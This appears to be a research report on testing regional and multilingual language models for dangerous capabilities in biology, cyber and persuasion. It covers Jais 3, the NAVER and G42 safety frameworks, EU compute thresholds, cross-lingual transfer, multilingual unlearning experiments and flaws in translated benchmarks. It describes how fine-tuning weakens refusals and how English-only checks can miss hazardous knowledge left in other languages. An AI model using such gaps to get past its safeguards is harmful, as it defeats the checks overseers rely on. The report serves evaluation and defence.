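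The way Jais 3 was trained gives some idea of what such tests might find. Its developers started from instruction-trained K2 Horizon chat models and mixed K2 Horizon's training data back in to preserve the models' reasoning and agent skills. The Jais 3 models score between 9 and 35 points higher than their parents on average across the Arabic tests. As with SEA-LION, an evaluator should expect harmful skills to survive along with the useful ones, and Jais 3 to be better than its parent at using them in Arabic. The developers also cite earlier research showing that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so Jais 3's refusals need fresh testing regardless of how K2 Horizon performed.

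Any multiple-choice test would also need new scoring. *Jais 3* argues that scoring by the probabilities of the answer letters, the usual method for WMDP, doesn't suit models that reason at length before answering. Its developers instead let each model write out its answer and had another model identify and grade the final choice. Running WMDP on Jais 3 in the standard way would cut off the model's reasoning and might well give too low a score.

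Safety claims for two other models are even less specific. *Jais 2* (2026), which covers an earlier generation of models trained from scratch, concludes that they showed "robust safety performance". The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), on a Korean model from the internet company NAVER, lists harmlessness among the qualities its developers evaluated in Korean and English. In this field, harmlessness usually means avoiding toxic, biased or otherwise harmful answers, which also concerns safeguards.

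Outside testers cover some of what developers leave out. The ROK-FORTRESS benchmark, for example, includes Korean models. The Frontier Model Forum summarises a joint exercise that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led with government bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa and elsewhere. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages to test safeguards, not capabilities.

### What NAVER and G42 promise to test

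NAVER and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group whose company Inception worked on the first Jais models, have both published safety frameworks like those of the largest American developers. In its first framework, NAVER (2024) committed to assessing the risk of losing control of its most advanced AI systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. For misuse, NAVER sorted systems by their purpose and their need for safeguards, and gave biochemical weapons as an example of a dangerous special use. The framework names three Korean datasets, which cover social bias and sensitive questions. NAVER also held a public exercise in April 2024 in which participants tried to provoke harmful answers in seven areas, including cyberattacks and disinformation. Such an exercise can show that a model will give harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how much the model could help a hacker.

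*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' safety frameworks. METR found that nine set capability thresholds and seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities. NAVER's 2024 framework did neither, and without a threshold there is no agreed response to a given test score.

The replacement, NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), moves further from capability testing. It sorts services, such as a shopping assistant, by their field, how widely people use them and how much harm they could do to people's lives, finances or equal treatment. High-impact services in sensitive fields get an assessment before launch and further evaluation afterward, but the three-month schedule is gone. The framework doesn't specify any tests for cyber, biology or persuasion, or which languages to test in. It contains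 no results, though NAVER refers to a regular progress report on its safety activities and outcomes.

NAVER runs services for tens of millions of people, often combining several models, and the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another. That is a sensible argument for assessing each service. But assessing NAVER's shopping assistant won't show what people could do with a model whose weights are public.

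G42's framework is closer to the American ones. It sets thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, and lists advanced manipulation only as a possible later addition. In the text METR quotes, a model reaches the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or helps design a new one that could do substantially more damage. It reaches the cyber threshold if it can automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage. METR also counts G42 among the seven companies that commit to drawing out their models' full capabilities. METR advised G42 on the framework, so it is not a disinterested judge.

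Neither threshold depends on language, so a model that crosses one only in Arabic has still crossed it. However, G42's summary doesn't commit the company to testing in any particular language, including Arabic. This matters for the decision to publish weights, because G42 allows open-source release only at the lowest of its four security levels, which is for models with no significant security risk.

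G42 has promised to publish results, and its summary of the framework mentions annual transparency reports. The Emirati newspaper Aletihad also mentions annual external reviews. Finance Middle East describes an X-Risks Leaderboard, built on an evaluation suite at Inception, that measures AI models' cyber, chemistry and biology risks. This is the right kind of tool, and scores for the Jais models in both Arabic and English would be very informative, but G42's summary gives no scores for any model.

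### What the rules require

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. Under the accompanying Code of Practice, which METR quotes, signatories treat CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks, with measurable risk levels for each. These categories would cover all three domains of dangerous-capability testing, but only for models above the compute threshold or those the European Commission designates individually.

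Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the larger Apertus took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, about two-thirds of the threshold. For other models, a common rule of thumb gives a rough figure:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. For Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, close to the team's own estimate. *Jais 3* lists the figures for its K2 Horizon parents. The parent of the 32-billion-parameter model used all its parameters on 21.9 trillion tokens, or about 4.2 × 10²⁴. The parent of the 375-billion-parameter model used 23.6 billion parameters per token on 15.1 trillion tokens, or about 2.1 × 10²⁴. Later training to handle longer texts adds roughly a tenth to both figures. The estimates leave out reinforcement learning, the generation of synthetic text and the Arabic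 training itself. For the smaller model to reach the threshold, these would have to use as much compute as training on another 28 trillion tokens, which is more than its parent's entire pretraining.

All three models therefore appear to fall below the 10²⁵ threshold, though about 7 trillion more training tokens would take Apertus over it. The Jais figures also show that the amount of computing used in training is only a loose guide to ability. The largest Jais model scores higher than the 32-billion-parameter model on six of seven Arabic dialect tests, although its parent model took about half as much computing as the smaller model's parent. A developer that stays under the threshold avoids a legal presumption but still has to find out what its model can do.

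The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026 are voluntary pledges that came out of India's AI Impact Summit, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). One concerns data on how people use AI. In the other, signatories commit to developing "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for evaluation in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as signatories, along with the Indian companies and projects Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. So the pledge covers some developers of regional models as well as the American companies whose models people prompt in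 Indian languages.

The commitment's stated purpose is to make AI work well for more people, so a signatory could keep it by testing medical advice in Hindi and never test for help with weapons. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) worry that even for ordinary uses, the commitment could become a box-checking exercise. They point out that a health test translated from English may barely cover tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in the West. They want local experts to help write the tests, people independent of the companies to run them, and companies to publish detailed results regularly.

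Ordinary tests of this kind would still help evaluators assess dangerous capabilities, because evaluators need them to find out which language a model is strongest in. If the signatories use the tests to improve their models' Tamil, the models will probably also become more useful to an attacker who writes in Tamil, so evaluators will need to repeat the dangerous-capability tests.

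## How far do capabilities carry over from one language to another?

Developers have published very few dangerous-capability results for regional models, so evaluators must often estimate what a model can do in one language from its scores in another. That estimate depends on cross-lingual transfer, which is a model's ability to use knowledge or skills in one language that it learned from text in another. If transfer were complete, a test would give the same result in any language the model reads well. If there were no transfer, a model could answer virology questions in Tamil only if it had been trained on Tamil text about virology, and only a Tamil test would show whether it could. Real models fall between these extremes, and the amount of transfer depends on the skill.

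### How knowledge crosses between languages

Suppose a model has read about a laboratory technique only in English, and a user asks about it in Tamil. The model may convert the Tamil question into much the same internal form as an English one. If so, it can use what it learned from English, and its weaker Tamil matters only for reading the question and writing the answer.

Alternatively, the model may recall a fact only in the language in which it learned that fact. The Tamil question would then not elicit what the model learned from English, and an English test would miss whatever it learned only from Tamil.

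Models that write out their reasoning before answering could also reason in English, whatever the language of the prompt. Their skill in Tamil would then depend largely on how well they reason in English. A single model may do all of these things, depending on the fact or task.

The best evidence here for a shared internal form comes from Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. The team gave Llama 3.1 8B, an English-centred model with 32 layers, the same school chemistry questions in several languages and compared the activations layer by layer. They looked for layers where questions that resembled one another in one language also did so in the others. They also wanted activations that did not cluster by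 language, which they measured as:

language specificity = S(same language) − S(different languages)

Here S is the average similarity between the activations for two questions with different content. A value near zero means that two questions in the same language are no more alike than two in different languages.

Layers 8 to 23 met both conditions. Earlier layers mostly process the surface features of each language, and later ones prepare output in that language. The team found a similar region in the multilingual model BLOOM (layers 5 to 22 of 30), but a much narrower one in Qwen 2.5 (layers 19 to 24). The team chose the cut-off for language specificity separately for each model after looking at the curves, so the exact boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

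### Removing chemistry in one language

One way to test whether a model uses the same knowledge in every language is to remove some knowledge in one language and see whether it disappears in the others. This is more direct than comparing activations, since similar activations don't prove that the knowledge is shared. The result also matters for safety, because developers usually use English text to remove hazardous knowledge from models.

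Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu used high-school chemistry as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They first trained Llama on the answers to 203 chemistry questions in all seven test languages, along with answers to questions on history and law. They then tried to remove the chemistry knowledge and keep the rest. One method was gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the whole model to make the right answers less likely. The table shows the percentage of chemistry questions the model still answered correctly.

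| Removal | English | Spanish | Portuguese | German | French | Italian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 78 | 80 | 64 |
| Gradient ascent, English text only | 28 | 55 | 43 | 48 | 49 | 49 | 48 |
| Gradient ascent, Hindi text only | 86 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 78 | 80 | 2 |
| Layer 9 only, with English, Spanish and Portuguese text | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Removing the knowledge in English partly carried over, lowering scores in the other languages by 16 to 31 points, but removing it in Hindi did not carry over at all. After the English removal, the model scored lowest in English, at 28%, but still answered 55% of the questions correctly in Spanish. A developer who removes virology from a model with English text and then checks the removal only with the English WMDP exam could therefore miss knowledge that is still accessible in other languages.

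The last row of the table comes from a more targeted method, adapted from the one the WMDP team used to remove hazardous knowledge. It changes a single layer so that chemistry questions produce activations close to random noise, while activations for other material stay the same. Changing layer 9, inside the shared region, removed the chemistry knowledge even in the four languages not used for the removal. The average score on history and law fell only from 59% to 55%. Changing layer 30 had almost no effect. Changing layer 2 removed the chemistry knowledge but also ruined other abilities, and the German score on history and law fell from 58% to 1%. The method worked less well on Qwen 2.5, where average chemistry accuracy fell from about 43% to 16%.

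The scores near zero are suspiciously low. The exam's questions have four options, so a model with no chemistry knowledge should still get about a quarter of them right by guessing, provided it gave usable answers. The team also used the activations to estimate the probability the model gave to correct English answers, which was 23% before the chemistry training, 29% after it and 1.5% after the removal at layer 9. They conclude that the knowledge is gone and not merely hidden. But a model that had lost only its new chemistry knowledge should have returned to about 23%, so the change probably disrupted how it handles chemistry questions in general. Even so, changing one layer disrupted answers in all seven languages, which is good evidence that the languages share a stage of processing.

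The Hindi result is weaker evidence that models keep separate knowledge for each language. The team had taught the chemistry in every language, so the model may have learned a separate Hindi version that the Hindi removal then destroyed. Gradient ascent could also have lowered the Hindi scores by damaging the model's Hindi output without removing its chemistry knowledge, which is consistent with the fall in accuracy on history and law in Hindi from 23% to 11%. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen to a fact that a model had read in only one language.

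### Measuring transfer with arithmetic

Arithmetic is good for measuring transfer because the right answer is the same in every language. Enevoldsen and colleagues started from 100 templates for school word problems, in which a program can change the names and numbers. Native speakers, with help from language models, translated the templates and adapted currencies, units and cultural references. The 15 languages were English, German, Dutch, Danish, Icelandic, French, Italian, Russian, Ukrainian, Estonian, Hindi, Marathi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. Each template had 20 versions per language, for a total of 30,000 matched problems.

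The team tested 35 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 11 of these both with and without written reasoning, making 46 configurations in total. Most of the models came from families centred on English or Chinese, such as Qwen, Gemma and Olmo. The exceptions were EuroLLM and Apertus, which were built for many languages.

To separate the influences on a score, the team used a mixed-effects model. This is a statistical model that estimates general effects, such as that of model size, while allowing for the peculiarities of particular models, problems and languages. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the model has the form:

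ln(p / (1 − p)) = general effects + adjustments for the model and its family, the problem, the language, and the pairing of model and language

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is zero when p is 50%. The general effects include model size, written reasoning and resource level, which is measured by the logarithm of the language's page count in Common Crawl. They also include typological distance, which is how much a language's grammar differs from English grammar across 103 features such as word order and case marking. The last column of the table applies each effect to a model that would otherwise score 50%.

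| Factor | Change | Effect on log-odds | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3.6 times as many parameters | +1.77 | 85% |
| Resource level | 7.3 times as many pages | +0.77 | 68% |
| Reasoning | Switched on | +0.67 | 66% |
| Typological distance | One standard deviation further from English | −0.25 | 44% |

The ranking also compares changes of one standard deviation in model size and resource level, so it depends partly on which models and languages the team chose. Including languages with as little text as Kinyarwanda or Fijian would have widened the range of resource levels and probably made the effect of resource level look larger. Comparing doublings avoids this problem. Doubling a model's parameters adds about 1 to the log-odds, and doubling the number of pages adds about a quarter. Doubling model size therefore has the same effect as about four doublings of text, or roughly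 15 times as much text.

Larger models also depend less on how much text is available in a language. The effect of resource level is 0.77 for a model of average size and about 0.51 for a model one standard deviation larger. Some of this is a ceiling effect, because strong models already answer nearly everything correctly in English and can improve only in other languages. Removing every model that scored above 90% in English shrank the interaction between size and resource level by about 30%. Greater size did not reduce the penalty for grammatical distance.

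Typological distance is strongly correlated (0.8) with how finely a model splits a language into tokens, so their effects are hard to separate. The team also checked whether a model did worse on a language when it split that language more finely than other models did, and found no clear effect. This result doesn't rule out the more extreme tokenizer problem that SEA-LION's developers describe.

### Does reasoning happen in English?

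Written reasoning also narrows the gap between languages. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 1.7B's average advantage in English over the other languages fell from 27.5 points to 16. This fits the idea that models reason in English, but it doesn't prove it, because working step by step could help in any language.

The team also checked where solutions went wrong by looking for each problem's known starting numbers and intermediate results in the model's answer. The effect of resource level grew at each stage, from 0.32 for the starting numbers to 0.45 for the intermediate results and 0.77 for the final answer. This doesn't fit well with the idea that models translate each problem into English and then work as well as they do on English problems, because most of the loss should then occur when they read the question. However, early errors would produce some of the growth by spoiling later steps.

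According to Enevoldsen and colleagues' summary, *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models have smaller gaps between languages, but that training text in the target language makes a large difference. This too suggests that models don't do all their reasoning in English.

### What the Marathi comparison means

Enevoldsen and colleagues express the drop in performance in a low-resource language as an equivalent reduction in model size. They estimate that a model with 32 billion parameters performs in Marathi like one with 10 billion in English. Switching to Marathi therefore lowers the model's score about as much as replacing it with a model a third of the size, but this does not mean that the model has lost two-thirds of its knowledge.

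The figure comes from the average effects in the statistical model, but the scores of individual language models suggest a considerably larger loss. The table compares large models tested in Marathi with much smaller models from the same family tested in English, all without written reasoning.

| Family | Large model in Marathi | Small model in English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion parameters: 72.0% | 3 billion: 81.5% |
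| Qwen 3 | 32 billion: 87.7% | 4 billion: 92.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27 billion: 86.9% | 4 billion: 93.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion: 86.7% | 4 billion: 87.1% |

In all four model families, a model with about 30 billion parameters did worse in Marathi than one with 3 or 4 billion did in English. For these models, the loss in performance from switching from English to Marathi is closer to that from shrinking the model by a factor of eight or ten than by a factor of three.

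Some of that penalty comes from formatting rather than arithmetic. The instructions asked for the final answer in a marked box, and the team counted any response without a readable answer as wrong. Models followed this instruction 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% in Marathi. The team treats following the instruction as part of the task, which is reasonable for a test of usefulness. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, it could be a serious mistake, because an attacker can use a correct answer that isn't in a box.

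The comparison also doesn't apply directly to a model built for Marathi, because its developer can gather Marathi books, newspapers and transcripts to train on far more text than the page counts reflect. Such a model would probably have a smaller penalty, and might have none.

### Predicting scores in an untested language

If resource level and grammar explain most of the differences between languages, an evaluator might be able to predict a score without running a test. Enevoldsen and colleagues tried this by leaving out one language at a time, fitting their statistical model to the other 14 and predicting the scores in the missing one. Their predictions for individual language models were off by 6.0 percentage points on average, which was 39% better than assuming that each model would match its average score in the other languages.

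A small sample of problems in the missing language can improve the prediction, but it can also make it worse:

| Templates tried in the new language | Average error for a particular model (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 2.7 |

With only one or two templates, the effect of which problems the tester happens to pick outweighs the information the sample adds. Ten templates are enough to improve the prediction noticeably, and native speakers could translate and check that many fairly quickly. But every prediction also relies on the model's scores in 14 other languages, so the method saves little work for someone who has only an English result.

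The average errors also hide that the method is weakest for regional models. Resource level and the other language features explained 92% of the variation in how hard each language was for models in general, but only 23% of the variation in how well particular models did in particular languages, beyond what the model's overall ability and the language's difficulty would predict. These are γ and δ, respectively, in the equation that Zhang and colleagues used for refusals. A regional model is built to have an unusual δ, which the language features explain poorly.

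How well capabilities carry over between languages can be hard to predict, even for models that aren't built for a particular region. Olmo 3.1 32B, an English-centred model, scored 96% in English, 57% in Icelandic and 19% in Estonian.

The team also allowed each problem's difficulty to differ by language, and this variation (a standard deviation of 0.92) was greater than the variation between pairings of model and language (0.61). The problems were simple and native speakers had checked the translations, so evaluators can expect at least as much variation in translated virology questions.

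### Why did Apertus do so badly in English?

The first version of Apertus 70B scored 22.7% in English, where the statistical model predicted 75%. Its average in the other 14 languages was 58.5%. An evaluator who tested it only in English would have concluded that it could barely do school arithmetic.

Enevoldsen and colleagues treat this as a peculiarity of one model in one language and give no cause. A lack of English training is an unlikely explanation, because about 60% of Apertus's training text was in English. A lack of mathematical ability doesn't fit either. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 58.5% in the other 14 languages, nearly twice the 30.8% scored by the smaller Apertus 8B, but in English it scored slightly below the 8B model's 25.2%.

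Most likely, something about the English prompt led the model to give its answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Apertus's instruction training might have caused this, for example by teaching it to present answers differently in English. The team has published the models' responses, so anyone could check whether many of the English answers contain the right number outside the answer box, which would mean the scoring is at fault. If the reasoning itself is wrong, the result is harder to explain.

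Either way, the English score was a poor guide to what the model could do. This is a real example of a false rule-out from an English test, on harmless material and with a model trained on more than 1,000 languages. A tester could have caught it easily, because a 36-point gap in favour of the other languages is large enough to show up in a quick test in two or three of them. Reading a few dozen of the English answers would then probably reveal the cause.

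Apertus was not typical of the multilingual models. On average, the EuroLLM models scored 7 points higher in English than in other languages. The gap was about 42 points for the Olmo 2 family and 25 points for Olmo 3, both English-centred. You would expect this pattern if training on more languages makes a model's abilities more even across languages, but these families also differ in age, training methods and much else.

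### From arithmetic to dangerous skills

School arithmetic is a narrow test of transfer. It needs almost no specialised vocabulary and no facts about the world, while a question about growing a virus may need both. Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that the size of each effect may differ in other subjects, and that a good score is not evidence of general ability in a language. Their study also includes no languages with very little text. Icelandic, one of its lower-resource languages, has more than ten times Kinyarwanda's share of the crawl. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, and the team left out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest Jais 3 model is a mixture-of-experts model, so the estimates may not hold for it.

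*Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2025) covers a wider range of skills, but only in Japanese and English. The researchers ran 19 tests on 35 models. Eleven were trained mainly on English, 15 were further pretrained on Japanese, five were trained from scratch mainly on Japanese, and four were multilingual. They used versions without instruction training so that differences in how developers taught models to chat would not affect the results.

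Models that did well in English on academic subjects, arithmetic and programming also did well on the same tasks in Japanese, with correlations of 0.91, 0.94 and 0.98. The results were quite different for questions about Japanese history, geography and society. On one set of these questions, scores were negatively correlated with scores on most of the English tests, so the models that did best in English tended to do worse on questions about Japan.

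The researchers then used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that explain most of the differences in scores. They compared the first two abilities with the amount of computing used to train on text in each language, measured as parameters multiplied by training tokens.

| Underlying ability | Share of variation in scores | Main tests | Correlation with computing (logarithm) |
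|---|---|---|---|
| General | 65.2% | Nearly all, in both languages | 0.92 with computing on English text |
| Japanese | 15.4% | Knowledge of Japan, translation from English into Japanese | 0.78 with computing on Japanese text |
| Arithmetic and programming | 7.0% | Arithmetic and code, in both languages | No scaling relationship identified |

The amount of computing spent on English text had little relation to Japanese ability (0.16). The team found the same abilities when they repeated the analysis without the models that had undergone continued pretraining. They conclude that Japanese text mainly helps a model learn about Japan and translate into Japanese, and that it isn't needed for academic subjects or code.

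This is encouraging for using English tests, since biology exams and hacking tasks draw on academic knowledge and programming. But as with rankings on translated tests, a high correlation doesn't mean scores are equal, so a threshold set in English could still be wrong in Japanese. General ability was also slightly more closely related to total compute (0.94) than to compute used on English text, so the study can't show that English text in particular was responsible. The models are also mostly from 2023 and 2024. Japanese has plenty of digital text, so transfer into Khmer or Lao could be much weaker.

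How developers trained the models also affected the results. Japanese models trained from scratch were fairly small but did about as well as others on most of the Japanese tests, though they did worse on arithmetic and code. Continued pretraining starts from a model that already has those skills. An evaluator might therefore expect a regional model adapted from a strong English-centred one to be better at hacking than a similar-sized model trained from scratch on mostly local text. If so, the adapted model is more urgent to test, and the English results for the model it was adapted from are a sensible place to start.

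Local knowledge is harder to assess. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* shows that models learn about Japan from Japanese text, but the questions were also in Japanese, so the models might not be able to give the same answers in English. If they can, an English-speaking evaluator could find out what a model learned from local sources by asking about the right subjects. Otherwise, an English test would miss that knowledge, however well the evaluator chose the questions. Asking a regional model the same local questions in both languages would be a simple way to find out.

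## What does translation do to a test?

Testing a model on the same question in English and Tamil requires translation, which may not preserve the question's exact meaning. Much multilingual testing carries this risk. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), an audit from Microsoft Research India, covers 51 benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. Of the language versions of these datasets, 56% were translated from English, 8% were partially adapted, and 36% were native-authored, meaning that people wrote the questions in that language from the start. Hardly any of the datasets test safety in low-resource languages, so an evaluator who wants a dangerous-capability test in Khmer will probably have to make one, and the obvious way to start is to translate an English test.

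### How a good question goes wrong

Suppose the task in a biology test is to pick the pea plant with wrinkled seeds, given that plants with round seeds carry at least one dominant gene, R. The options are RR, Rr, rr and R, and the correct answer is rr. But Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, has no capital letters. If the translator spells the symbols in Devanagari, RR, Rr and rr all become the same two characters. Even a model that applies the genetics correctly can then only guess among the three identical options.

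This question is made up, but *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), a report from NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, describes the same fault in translations of ARC-Challenge, a school science test. The team had leading language models translate that test and MBPP, a set of short programming problems, using a generic prompt. The translations were generally fluent, but some changed the task. They could weaken or drop the "except" in "all of the following except", which reverses the right answer. They could also use the same everyday word for "theory", "hypothesis" and "prediction".

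Programming terms were just as easy to mistranslate. A substring is an unbroken run of characters, while a subsequence can skip some, so a translator who uses one word for both changes the program the model has to write. The translating models also sometimes corrected mistakes in the English questions without flagging the changes. This may improve a question, but it means the translated test no longer matches the English one.

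Some failures are cruder, such as missing text. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) checked five English tests that DeepL, a translation service, had translated into 20 European languages. In HellaSwag, which asks which ending best continues a passage, 327 of the 10,042 questions had empty answer options in at least one language, apparently because DeepL translated sentence fragments poorly. Short, self-contained questions did much better. On an automatic quality scale from 0 to 1, typical scores were 0.97 to 0.98 for the easier and harder ARC questions together, but only 0.42 to 0.65 for HellaSwag. In all five tests, longer passages tended to get lower scores. Exam questions should therefore translate better than the long instructions that often come with agent tasks.

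Most of these errors make a question harder, but a translation can also give the answer away. Suppose a question asks the model to complete "The doctor gave the child a(n)..." with antibiotic, vaccine, sedative or painkiller, and the correct answer is vaccine. The English article fits all four options. In Spanish, the translator has to choose between *un* and *una*, and only the word for vaccine is feminine. If the translator writes *una*, a model that knows some Spanish grammar can choose correctly without knowing any medicine.

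A translation's phrasing can affect scores even when its meaning is right. Translated text often keeps the word order and phrasing of the original language, which linguists call translationese. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) compared human and machine translations of questions from MMLU, a widely used English exam in 57 subjects. In French, models generally did better on the human translations. In Yoruba, a low-resource language of West Africa, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both English-centred models, did considerably better on the machine translations. Singh and colleagues think this is because the models had learned much of their Yoruba from machine-translated text, so the clumsier machine translations were closer to their training data.

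If they are right, the effect could be strong in regional models. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat have released 2.8 trillion tokens of training text in 22 Indian languages, all of it machine-translated from English. A model trained on that text might handle a machine-translated question well but do poorly when the same question is phrased the way a native speaker would ask it. A machine-translated test would then overstate how much the model could help that speaker.

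### How often it happens

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* gives the best estimate of how many errors get past automatic checks. For each English test, the team wrote separate instructions for translating, judging and correcting, and refined them by hand. A language model translated every question, and another step scored each translation out of 100. Translations that scored below 98 were corrected and scored again. About 90% passed the first time.

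Native speakers then reviewed a random fifth of the translations that had passed and judged 26.9% of that sample invalid. The most common problems across all the reviewed material were terms left in English, mistranslations, and missing or repeated text. Reviewers judged 95.9% of the Nepali translations valid, but only 49.2% of the Urdu and 46.6% of the Tamil.

An error rate of 27% could easily change the result of a rule-out. Suppose a model would score 60% on a sound four-option test. If 27% of the questions are so badly translated that it can only guess, its score falls to about 51%. A developer with a threshold of 55% would then wrongly clear the model, even though it is no less capable. This example is close to a worst case, because models can often answer flawed questions.

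Language models used to translate dangerous-capability tests may refuse to translate text that looks harmful. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated seven English test sets, several of which consist of harmful requests, into 11 languages. In a trial on 70 Thai items, GPT-4o failed on five under one set of instructions, and some of its failures looked like refusals. In the full run, 978 translations from two of the sets needed repair, though repeated attempts fixed all but four. A tester who dropped the failed translations could remove the most dangerous questions from the test. Translators can also soften a request without refusing it, which is harder to notice.

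Al Sahili and colleagues found that 1.2% of the translations they audited were still in English, even though these had passed the format checks. A language model from a different family rated 99.6% of the translations it assessed as keeping their meaning. This is weak reassurance, though it looks far better than the Indian result. No native speaker checked it, and the automatic judge in the Indian study had passed every translation that native speakers later rejected.

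### Questions about somewhere else

A perfectly translated question can still be a poor one for the people who speak the language. For example, a question about American accounting rules still requires knowledge of those rules when it is translated into Telugu. To find out how many MMLU questions have this problem, Singh and colleagues took 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. At least three people reviewed each question and noted whether answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

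They found that 28% of the questions depended on knowledge of a particular culture or region. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. The share that depended on culture or region was 68% in the humanities, but only about 5% in medicine (19 of 350 questions) and at most about 3% in science, mathematics and computing (30 of 950). None of the 50 questions on computer security or the 50 on clinical knowledge did. With samples that small, the true share in each of those two subjects could still be as high as 6%, but foreign content is clearly a minor problem for technical exams. Mistranslation is a bigger problem. Reviewers of Google's translations changed 36.9% of the questions they looked at, although many of the changes may only have improved the style.

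Culture-bound questions also affect comparisons between models. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the full sample, then again on each kind of question. Compared with the full-sample ranking, each language had an average of 3.4 rank changes on questions free of cultural content and 5.7 on culture-bound questions. A persuasion test has to deal with local politics, so it will have far more culture-bound material than a chemistry test.

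In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether translated tests agree with people's judgments. They ranked 30 models by their scores on eight tests in up to five languages: Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian. They then compared these rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

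| Test | Content | How the test was made | Correlation with users' rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | School mathematics | Translated | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| ARC | School science | Machine-translated | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| XQuAD | Answering questions about a text | Translated | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| MMLU, Chinese only | Exams in 57 subjects | Machine-translated | 0.47 |
| Global MMLU, Chinese only | The same exams | Human-translated | 0.49 |
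| CMMLU, Chinese only | Chinese exams | Native-authored | 0.68 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that translation isn't enough and that languages need tests of their own. The Chinese comparison supports this only weakly, because it covers one language and one native-authored test. It also includes only 30 models, so the margins of error are wide, at roughly 0.4 to 0.8 for the Chinese exams and 0.1 to 0.7 for the translated ones. If the difference is real, translation quality probably isn't the cause, since human translators improved the correlation by only 0.01. The subject matter is a likelier explanation.

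The high correlations for mathematics and science are more useful here. They suggest that translated technical tests can rank models sensibly, which agrees with what Dhar and colleagues found. But chat users' votes are a poor measure of whether a model can exploit a software flaw.

### Starting from local questions

The alternative to translating a test is to collect questions that people wrote in the language. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) did this with local exams in 44 languages. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, 32 of them African. The questions come from school and university exams and from tests for professional certificates and regional licences, such as driving licences. Native speakers checked them, and about 78% had not been published before.

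GPT-5.5 then translated every question into English. Tests are usually translated from English, so here any damage from translation falls on the English version. The two versions can also be compared to see whether a model can use its local knowledge in English. GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions by how far the answer depends on place. They range from subjects such as physics, where the answers are the same everywhere, to subjects such as folk practices or local historical figures, which people have written about mainly in the local language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over languages.

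| Model | Same everywhere: original | Same everywhere: English | Local sources: original | Local sources: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9 | 72.1 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7 | 66.8 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 41.4 | 50.6 | 32.2 | 32.8 |

GPT-5.5 scored about 3 points lower in English on the questions with universal answers and 9 points lower on the local ones. Part of the 9-point drop may come from names and terms that have no good English equivalent, and part from facts that the model recalls more easily in the language in which it learned them. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who asked about local knowledge only in English would have underestimated the model.

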